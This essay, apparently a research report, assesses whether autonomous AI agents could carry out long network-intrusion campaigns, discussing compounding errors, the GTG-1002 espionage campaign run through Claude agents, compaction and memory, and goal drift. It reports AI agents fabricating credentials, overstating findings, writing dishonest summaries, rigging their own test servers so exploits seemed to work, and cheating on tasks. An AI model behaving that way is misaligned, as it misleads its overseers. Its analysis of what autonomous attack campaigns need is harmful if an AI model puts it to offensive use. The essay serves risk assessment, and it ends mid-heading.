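Some researchers think compounding errors make long autonomous work infeasible. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of this argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which Sinha and colleagues cite. (An autoregressive model produces text one piece at a time, each depending on those before it.) Others reply that agents correct their own errors, so p^n doesn't apply to them.

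*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) presents the most direct evidence for the pessimists. It tested nine models on four artificial tasks, including one in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one point at a time. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded at four steps, but only 27% of the time at 16. A p^n curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

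These models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old or small, so they are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Runs were already far longer in 2025, when Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers from a dictionary in a single turn, correctly at least 80% of the time. If every error spoils the total, that implies about one error in 10,000 steps. This task is much simpler than working in an unfamiliar network, but the result shows how quickly a limit found in one generation of models can become irrelevant.

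Mittal calls eventual collapse "a mathematical certainty". This is true of any agent, human or AI, with a constant rate of uncaught errors, but the collapse could come after 16 steps or after 16 million.

The optimists have some evidence that agents are getting better at recovering from errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat them. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of six benchmarks, one of which consisted of hacking exercises. But that consistency could come from making fewer errors, fixing more of them, or both.

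Self-correction raises p in the repair formula, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with n. An agent could avoid this only if it could fail at the whole task and try again. With a 13% chance per attempt, it would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts on the same network aren't independent, though, because the defenders learn from them. An intruder willing to accept any victim could instead try thirty organisations and expect to succeed at about four, but one that needs a particular electricity company doesn't have this option.

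So an agent can still complete a long campaign despite compounding, but only if it leaves very few harmful errors uncorrected. For an 80% chance of completing 2,000 dependent steps, it can leave such an error in at most about one in 9,000 steps. None of these experiments measures that rate for the newest agents over weeks of work.

The most useful data would come from many runs on tasks that take a skilled person hundreds of hours, with a record of each harmful error and whether the agent fixed it. If the rate of unfixed errors stays the same or rises on comparable work, the pessimists are right about how success declines as tasks get longer, though the rate might still be low enough for a campaign. If the rate falls as the agent learns about its surroundings, success over long periods will be higher than p^n implies.

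Researchers would also need to know whether errors cause one another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) proposes a "stickiness ratio", which compares how often a step is wrong after a wrong step with how often it is wrong after a correct one. But the ratio could be high just because difficult steps tend to follow one another. Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting errors into some runs and not others, as Sinha and colleagues did. Zhao's method of using the same opening steps in a short task and a long one would show whether length itself makes the work harder.

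Such tests would have to be large. If an agent completes 3,000 steps without leaving a harmful error, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would get the same result about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would complete a 2,000-step campaign only 14% of the time.

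## Invented credentials and overstated findings

Invented findings are harder to catch than most errors because the agent records them as successes in its notes. The best-known examples come from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

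The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code, gave it a target and started it. The scaffold divided the work into small tasks for several Claude agents, tracked the state of the attack and carried results from one session to the next. The agents mapped the target's systems, found and exploited flaws, and collected credentials (passwords, keys and certificates). They then moved to other machines and sorted the data they found by intelligence value. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The agents also kept files on everything they found, so an operator could resume an interrupted campaign or hand it to a colleague.

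Anthropic estimated from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials on other machines, and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter web summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator worked for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

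Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials, but they didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It is hard to see how the operators checked the agent's findings so quickly, since nobody can carefully check four hours of an agent's work in ten minutes. Some of the checking may have happened outside the two examples, since operators account for only about 5% of the time in them (taking the middle of each range), whereas Anthropic attributes 10 to 20% of the total effort to people. Software may also have done some of this work, because the scaffold could confirm independently that an exploit had worked. Or the operators may have let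 some false findings through. Which explanation is right matters for unaided campaigns, because an agent working alone could still use the software but would have no operator to check its findings.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a larger human role in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. After Claude listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude went on to the next step. CyberScoop counted at least four such reviews in Anthropic's diagram of the attack. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but said "you still need a human operator". The group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, which suggests that the agents did little when nobody was there to review their work.

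### What outside researchers doubted

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Beaumont also thought that existing defences already detected the techniques. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn objected that readers could verify very little of the report. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that Anthropic hadn't explained why it linked the group to Beijing. Klein did give CyberScoop some reasons, such as overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups.

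Anthropic also overstated one of its own findings. It originally wrote in its web summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders don't know where the model hallucinated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were. The full report gives no measure of how often errors occurred beyond the words "frequently" and "occasionally", and the web summary uses "occasionally" for both kinds of error. An operator could have ignored the problem if two credentials in a hundred were false, but the agents would have needed close supervision if forty were.

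Most of these criticisms concern how new, large or well documented the campaign was. The admission about false findings is easier to believe than the rest, because it makes both the attack and Anthropic's product look less impressive. It supports the claim that Claude invented findings in 2025, but not any estimate of how often.

### How an agent comes to report something false

Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude invented its findings. One likely cause is that much of the output from security tools is ambiguous. A scanner may flag a server as possibly vulnerable because of its version number, even though the owner has already fixed the flaw. A string in a settings file may be a live password, an expired one or the manufacturer's example. An agent has to turn such output into a statement, and "found a password" is shorter and more natural than "found a string that may once have been a password".

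*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's models, reports that when earlier models were asked to use a tool they didn't have, they often wrote out both the command and an invented result, as if a program had run.

Agents may also report success because their training and instructions encourage it. Developers train agents partly on whether they complete tasks, and a grader that can't distinguish a real result from a convincing report will reward both. The operator can add to this by asking for credentials without leaving an obvious place for "none found". *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The recurring failures included skipping checks that required almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Mythos 5 was far more capable than the models used in the GTG-1002 campaign, so these failures don't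 simply disappear as models improve.

Summaries can then remove any remaining caveats. For example, one agent writes that a password "appears to belong to an administrator but is untested". A second agent, combining twenty such reports, lists it under "administrator passwords". The plan based on that list treats administrator access as a fact, although no agent has lied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges a related problem in long coding sessions, where each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed. To address this, OpenAI lets the agent keep separate notes and search its earlier record, but this helps only if the agent looks up the original and the original was right.

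### What happens to one invented password

Suppose an agent finds an example password in a settings file that mentions a backup server. It records that it has the server's administrator password, stops looking for another way in, and spends two hours planning which backups to copy.

When the agent tries the password, the login fails, but the failure doesn't reveal the cause. The password could be false, or it could have changed last week, belong to a different account or work only from certain machines. If the agent treats its note as fact, it will look for a cause other than a false password. It tries the password on 40 other machines, and every attempt fails.

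When an agent tries passwords it has invented, defenders can see the failed logins. One failure is normal, since employees mistype passwords every day, but 40 from the same computer in an evening would stand out to anyone looking at the logs and give defenders a reason to examine the agent's foothold. The failures could also lock the accounts.

The false entry can remain in the agent's notes even after the password fails. The agent may record that the backup server rejected the password but keep it on its list in case it works somewhere else. Ten days later, a new session may start from a summary that mentions one unused administrator password, and the agent may begin the search again. Even a note marking the password as false might not prevent this. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, wrong answers in the record continued to mislead some models that had been told the answers were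 wrong.

A human intruder can make the same mistake but would usually remember that the password came from a settings file and looked odd, whereas an agent in a new session has only the notes.

### Claims that the network tests and claims that it doesn't

The password in this example was at least a claim that the network could test. The agent tried it, the server rejected it, and a more careful agent would have crossed it out. Many other claims in a campaign never meet such a test, or meet it only when it is too late to change the plan:

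| Claim | What would show that it is false | When |
|---|---|---|
| This password opens this account | A failed login | At once |
| This exploit works on this server | A failed attempt on that server | Within minutes |
| This document is secret | Someone finds it in public sources | Perhaps never |
| There is no other route to the control systems | Another search | Perhaps never |
| This server is critical to the plant | The plant keeps running without it | At the final step |
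| The defenders have noticed nothing | They expel the intruder | Too late |

The GTG-1002 report gives examples of credentials that didn't work and "critical discoveries" that were already public. Trying to log in would expose a bad credential, but no response from the network would reveal that a discovery was already public, so someone had to know that or look it up.

According to The Stack, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote in 2024 that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the patch for it. Running the code would probably have shown whether the flaw was real, but a security expert had accepted the claim and it had appeared in a published article.

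Over a long campaign, the untested claims probably do more damage. In terms of the repair formula, the agent catches nearly all of its false claims about logins but few of its false claims about importance. As a made-up example, suppose the agent makes 1,000 claims and 5% are false. The agent tests 900 of them against the network and catches 98% of the false ones, leaving about one. It catches only 20% of the false ones among the 100 untested claims, leaving four. A tenth of the claims could therefore account for about four-fifths of the surviving errors.

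Untested claims also tend to determine the plan. If an agent wrongly decides that a server controls a power station's breakers, it may spend three weeks reaching that server, and each successful login along the way would look like progress. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people mostly decided such questions, including which organisations to attack and which data was worth taking.

Invented credentials are probably more damaging than overstated findings in short thefts and in the early days of any intrusion. Defenders can detect the failed login that a false password causes, but not an agent's false belief about a document. In a closely watched network, a few failed logins in the first week could end the campaign before any mistaken judgement had time to matter. However, a scaffold can check a claimed login against the record of what happened, and no such record exists for whether a server is critical.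 Errors about passwords should therefore decline faster than errors about importance as agents and scaffolds improve.

The harm from a false finding also depends on the agent's goal. A spy who copies a worthless document loses little, because an analyst will discard it later, but an intruder who misunderstands a power station may lose months of work. The intruders in Ukraine seem to have guarded against this by testing beforehand whether the final step of their attack would work.

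### Checking findings in the UK government's trial

In 2026 the UK government tried using frontier models to find flaws in its own published code. In weekly sessions over a month, participants from nine government organisations found 407 weaknesses, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model use. Agents produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them, so the government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* lists triage (sorting findings by whether they are real and urgent) as essential.

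One team passed each body of code through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. Even so, a team member checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was really exposed and dealt with the remaining false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had the models investigate the results as leads.

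The trial shows that agents can remove some of one another's false findings, but it doesn't show how many were left. The government published no false-positive rate, so the 407 findings could have come from 500 candidates or from 5,000. Unlike an intruder, the reviewers could read the source code, worked with the departments concerned, and faced no defenders trying to remove them. An unaided agent would have to rely entirely on its checkers to catch false findings.

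### The exploits that followed the PHP patches

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released patches for two serious flaws. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, most of them nonfunctional and probably written by AI, according to Google's analysts. An exploit developer at the security company VulnCheck called many of those in use "garbage and nonfunctional" in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026). Most of the rest worked only in laboratory conditions.

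Many of the people who published these exploits apparently believed the exploits worked. *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (Taylor, 2026), a blog post from the day of the release, explains why. The models produced convincing records of successful attacks, but they had altered the test server in a way that gave it a severe weakness of its own. The exploits failed against an ordinary installation.

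These claims had been tested, but the agent had set up the test itself. An intruder's agent that rehearses an attack on its own copy of a target's system could make the same mistake and discover it only when it attacks the real system.

Defenders could easily see the failures. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. Some attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that attack automatically, so the total isn't a count of AI agents' mistakes.

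Human experts also published findings in the same week that they later withdrew. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the intruders had got in, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both claims concerned the cause of an event, which no quick test could settle. Outsiders were reading these reports and the companies corrected them within days, but nobody would read and correct the findings of an agent working alone.

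*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the two flaws first drew serious attention that month after a review by AI companies, so we shouldn't conclude that AI is bad at finding such flaws. According to the analyst Adrian Sanabria, the security companies Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits by 26 October and kept them private. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls. People with working exploits had good reasons not to publish them, so the public collection makes AI-written exploits look worse than they are. The collection does show how many false successes people will accept when they let an agent judge its own work.

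### Measured rates of fabrication

The best figures on how often models fabricate results come from system cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of a new model. When Anthropic gave models prompts that required a tool they didn't have, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 74% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, did so 15% of the time. When the prompt referred to a missing attachment or similar material, Mythos Preview hallucinated 6% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports the share of honest responses instead, so its percentages are 100 minus those given here.

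The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test that is closer to an agent reporting on its own work. In that test, 4.6% of summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). If each summary an agent wrote during a campaign independently had a 4.6% chance of being dishonest, the chance of at least one dishonest summary would reach 50% after about 15 summaries. Of 200 summaries, about nine would be dishonest on average.

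Those numbers are not forecasts. Tests like these are usually designed to elicit false answers, so the rate in everyday work is presumably lower. But neither test involved a hostile network or weeks of accumulated notes, and either could raise the rate.

Newer models mostly fabricate and overstate less. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. But in July, Anthropic had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also hallucinated factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. This can happen when a model answers more questions and declines fewer. In an intrusion, such an agent would record more correct facts about the network, but also slightly more false ones.

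## Losing track of the campaign: memory, notes and drift

A correct finding helps an agent only if it is in the model's context when the agent needs it, or stored where the agent will look. The state of a long task consists of the goal and any restrictions on how to pursue it, the plan, the facts found so far, the actions taken, and the paths ruled out. All of this has to be in the text that the scaffold sends the model or in files that the agent can open.

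| Part of the state | Where it usually is | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and restrictions | The opening instructions | A summary replaces them and omits a restriction |
| Plan | Recent messages or a plan file | The agent finishes a step and no longer knows what it was for |
| Facts found | Tool results, then summaries and notes | A summary drops a date, a source or a doubt |
| Actions taken | The record of commands | The agent repeats an action, or assumes it did something it only planned |
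| Paths ruled out | The agent's own reasoning | The reason disappears and the agent tries the path again |

The approaches an agent has ruled out are probably the easiest for it to forget, because a failed attempt often leaves nothing the agent can reread. The defenders' logs may record these failures better than the agent's own notes do.

### A fact that survives three compactions

Suppose an agent spends several weeks cataloguing a town library. In the first week, a librarian tells it that the atlases are on shelf 12 while builders repair the basement, and that they will go back downstairs on 14 March. The agent's next three summaries read:

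1. "Atlases on shelf 12 until mid-March, when basement repairs finish."
2. "Atlases on shelf 12. Basement under repair."
3. "Atlases: shelf 12. Basement closed, nothing to catalogue there."

On 20 March the agent finds shelf 12 empty and records 300 atlases as missing.

The second summary caused most of the error by leaving out the end date, which made a temporary arrangement look permanent. The third added a guess that a closed basement contains no books. Anyone checking only whether the summaries still gave the atlases' location would have passed all three.

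The agent wrote the third summary from the second, without seeing the librarian's words. Repeated compaction normally works this way. *RECAP* (2026) describes the agent summarising its current context, which includes the previous summary and whatever has happened since. Each compaction typically removes 90 to 99% of the text, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and the model may keep different things if it summarises the same record twice.

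### Longer context windows

Agents had this problem well before compaction became routine. The 2023 paper on PentestGPT, a research tool that used language models to guide authorised security tests, reported that the models lost track of earlier results and concentrated on their most recent work. Context windows at the time held only a few thousand tokens, compared with about 1.05 million (more than the whole of *War and Peace*) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

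A model may still make poor use of text that fits in its window. *Slipstream* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew, even though it contained all the relevant information. Many scaffolds therefore compact the record well before the window is full.

Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts. OpenAI tested its models on retrieving particular items from among eight similar ones in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. However, the test question specifies what to look for, whereas an agent has to realise by itself during a task that something it read earlier is relevant.

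Even these windows are too small for very long tasks. In one simulation where an agent runs a business for a year, models produce 60 to 100 million tokens.

### What compaction costs

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured how compaction affects performance by forcing it much more often than usual. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks, including software repairs and command-line work, with context limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with agents that kept their full history, Opus 4.5's scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. In an extreme version, the agent kept only the task and a summary that it rewrote after every action. Opus 4.5 then completed 70.2% of the software repairs instead of 70.0%, and Sol completed 82.4% instead of 84.4%.

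However, most of these tasks weren't very long. With the full history, the median software repair reached only 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for Sol, so at the loosest limit many runs wouldn't have needed compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks with limits of six or ten hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. At the lower threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later, and 0.38 when it began at 160,000.

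Compaction damaged the agents' instructions much more than their scores. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. The average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules don't explain why some agents began cheating, because those agents had started before their first compaction.

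A scaffold could have prevented this loss by repeating the original instructions after each compaction, as the one used by Belcak and colleagues does. But that wouldn't preserve instructions that arrive later. Salle and colleagues studied what happens to those in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given a total of 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

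Salle and colleagues think this is because an agent can recover a forgotten feature from the files it has already written, but can't recover a prohibition that way. An intruder's agent is in a somewhat worse position, because looking at a machine again to recover a forgotten fact carries some risk of detection, and a decision to leave one server alone until the end of the month may exist only in the agent's notes. An unaided agent would have no user adding instructions, but it would presumably make similar rules for itself, and I see no reason why summaries would preserve its own rules better than a user's.

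Developers have begun to train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the model summarises its own work during training and continues from the summary, while the scaffold keeps the most recent turns word for word. But as *RECAP* points out, the reward comes only at the end of the task, after many more actions and perhaps more compactions, so it is hard to tell which summary caused a failure. This should be even harder in tasks lasting weeks. Training may partly explain why GPT-5.4 withstood repeated compaction better than GPT-5.3-Codex, but Salle and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

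Deleting old tool results is a simpler method. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this improved results on an internal search test by 29%. In Salle and colleagues' own experiments, it worked about as well as an ordinary summary, and none of the alternatives they tried was reliably better.

### Running a simulated business for a year

The longest tests of coherence come from simulated businesses. The original *Vending-Bench*, from February 2025, gave the agent $500, charged it $2 a day and allowed it up to 2,000 messages to order stock, set prices and collect cash. The agent's context held the last 30,000 tokens, and it could store anything else in a scratchpad or two databases. Over five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average result, finishing with $2,218 against $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

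That run went wrong because the agent wrongly assumed, on the morning of a supplier's stated delivery date, that the goods had already arrived. When it couldn't stock the machine, it could have fixed the problem by waiting until the afternoon. Instead, it declared the business closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of context than with 30,000 or 10,000. Across nine models, the day the context filled up had almost no correlation (0.167) with the day sales stopped. Nine averages are too few to rule out a connection, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full. It also wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them.

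Current models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of deterioration. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Opus 5 averaged more than Opus 5.5, at $11,182, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

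Part of the improvement comes from better tools for notes and reminders, which the benchmark's second version gave the models. An agent can now remain coherent for a simulated year and still make mediocre decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what Astra earned.

Other researchers have simulated larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of a supermarket and of up to four online shops with a shared warehouse. The online-shop simulation, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), also makes the suppliers' behaviour reproducible. In Vending-Bench, language models write the suppliers' replies, so two runs of the same agent can differ because the suppliers reply differently.

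Forgetting would do an agent more harm in a network intrusion than in any of these businesses. In Vending-Bench, the agent receives a sales report every morning and can check its stock and bank balance at any time. It can therefore recover much of what it has forgotten, and nobody is trying to shut the business down. A simulated year also takes much less time than a real one, and the original runs lasted five to ten hours.

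In late 2026, Andon Labs had three leading models each run five real businesses for 77 hours without human help, in a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench* (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. But most new businesses run by people would also fail to make a profit in three days, so these losses are weak evidence about the models' coherence.

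### Goal drift and handover between agents

An agent can remember every fact correctly and still stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it with a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit, then exposed it to news and messages from colleagues that encouraged it to reduce emissions instead. All the agents drifted to some degree over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, seemingly in part because they increasingly copied patterns in their own record as it grew longer.

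Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift from the way the agent divided its money:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total. The score ranges from 0, when all the agent's money is in stocks that serve the goal, to 1, when all of it is in stocks that work against it. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0.

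The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, with the same instructions still in view. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, now generally drifted further from the goal than GPT-4o-mini had. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning enabled, usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

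In a harder version, the agent had instructions to reduce emissions at first and switch to profit once it passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini ran the 32 steps of the first phase and ten steps of the second before handing over to another model. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks. But they didn't sell the stocks bought earlier, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

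These results matter because a long campaign involves many handovers. Each new session takes over from an earlier one, even if the same model runs both, and the GTG-1002 agents kept files partly so that others could continue their work. An agent can also keep pursuing a goal from the first phase after it is no longer useful. For example, an agent that needs access to a few machines to reach a database might keep collecting machines after it has found the database.

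The comparison is limited because GPT-4o-mini is a weak model, and a campaign's earlier sessions would probably run on the same model as the later ones. The effect also depended heavily on the setting when Menon and colleagues tested it in a simulated emergency room. They also gave the new agent its predecessor's full messages. An agent that receives only a summary would see less of the pattern to copy, but it might accept the predecessor's mistaken plan without seeing how it came about.

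A handover can also be useful. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, a model made fewer errors when it started the second half afresh, as long as the halfway result was correct. A short record is probably better if the agent has fallen into bad habits, since it leaves them behind, but a full record makes false facts easier to check.

### Whether memory is a solved engineering problem

Belcak and colleagues make a good case that long context windows are unnecessary. In their example, an agent tosses a coin many times and must later recall one particular result. If the agent relies on fixed-length summaries, it will eventually lose some of the results. But if the scaffold saves every message to disk and lets the agent search them, nothing is lost, and the window can stay short.

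They tested the second half of this idea by storing long documents as files instead of putting them in the model's context. Across seven sets of questions, Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it received the whole text, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on all seven. GPT-6 Astra's searchable record works similarly.

Storage is more or less solved, but I don't think that's enough for a campaign, because the agent also has to retrieve the right information at the right time. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk and told the agent where it was, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One explanation is that the files the agent had written for its task already contained most of what it needed. Another is that an agent working from a summary doesn't know what the summary left out,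 so it has no reason to search.

Search also works poorly when the answer depends on the whole record. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on a test of finding information online, but 0.1 on one where the answer depended on almost every line of the text. Much of a campaign resembles the first test, since the agent needs one fact about one machine. But to decide whether it has tried every reasonable way into part of a network, the agent would need to consider most of what it has done there.

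*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents could use what they had stored. Each of its 701 tasks is divided into linked parts that the agent attempts in separate sessions. In one task, the agent buys six products over six sessions, and each must fit the earlier ones, as a stand must fit a television. Systems like those tested had scored close to the maximum on tests of recalling past conversations, but their average success rates on the linked tasks ranged from 9% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the individual purchases right but only 12% of the complete sets. No system completed any of the group travel plans, in which each new traveller's wishes refer to earlier travellers' bookings.

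Adding an external memory made little difference overall. GPT-5-mini completed 16% of the tasks when it saw its full history and between 12% and 20% with nine different memory systems. It gained most on long web searches, where the history was too large to use well. A simple keyword search of its past sessions raised its success rate on those from 6% to as much as 28%. He et al. found from the agents' records that some hadn't kept the relevant information, while others had it and didn't use it. Most of these models were small or are now old, and GPT-6 Astra would surely score higher. But the gap between recalling a fact and using it was very large, and better retrieval scores alone don't show that it has closed.

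Better storage also preserves mistakes. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes having a second model check each entry in a new summary for support in the tool results or the previous summary. The scaffold then deletes unsupported entries. This should catch an invented finding when it first appears, but if the finding gets through once, the previous summary will support it at every later check. The check would also have passed "Atlases: shelf 12", because the librarian did say so.

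Reminders could solve part of the timing problem. The library agent could have set one for 14 March, and the tools in Vending-Bench 2 allow this. But reminders don't help with a fact whose importance depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the librarian had also mentioned that books from one donor have two catalogue numbers. Weeks later, the agent finds that its total is 200 books higher than the library's. The explanation is in its notes, but the agent has to suspect the donor's books before it will search the notes for them.

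## Learning a target network over time

An agent that enters a company's network already knows a great deal about networks in general. Its training covered the manuals for common operating systems, firewalls and industrial controllers, so it will recognise most of the products it meets. But it doesn't know which of the company's 3,000 machines matter, who looks after them, or why one of them restarts every Thursday night. Documents contain some of this knowledge, and the rest may emerge only with time:

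| What the intruder lacks | What documents may show | What may emerge only with time |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines matter | Inventories and diagrams, often out of date | Which failures make the staff drop everything else |
| Who administers them | Job titles and staff lists | Who really does the work, and who covers in August |
| What normal activity looks like | Logs and schedules | Whether an odd event is a monthly routine |
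| How local equipment is configured | Settings files and operating procedures | Which settings the operators change in winter |

### Rob Joyce on knowing a network better than its owners

In 2016 Rob Joyce headed Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In a public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), he told security specialists how to make the unit's work harder. *NSA Top Hacker* (Hackett, 2016) quotes him as saying the key to the unit's success was "knowing that network better than the people who set it up".

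The people who set up a network know how they meant it to work, but an intruder sees what it has become, including the machines that everyone has forgotten. The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reports that Joyce's teams worked out who the key staff were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network extended, sometimes as far as the heating controls. Joyce also said that owners often missed suspicious activity in their own logs. When NSA hackers tested a network and came back two years later, they sometimes found the flaws they had reported still open, so some knowledge of a network stays valid for years.

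Joyce had a reason to stress the point because he was urging defenders to study their own networks. Outsiders also can't check how well his unit knew its targets. In the same talk, he said more cautiously that this was true "in many cases".

Joyce thought people overrated zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. He thought persistence and focus would get an intruder into a big corporate network without one. If he was right, agents' growing skill at finding new flaws removes only a small part of the difficulty of an intrusion. But by his account, even the NSA had very few zero-days in 2016. An agent that can find them easily may need to know less about a network to get through it, though it would still have to work out what to do there.

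### Volt Typhoon's return visits

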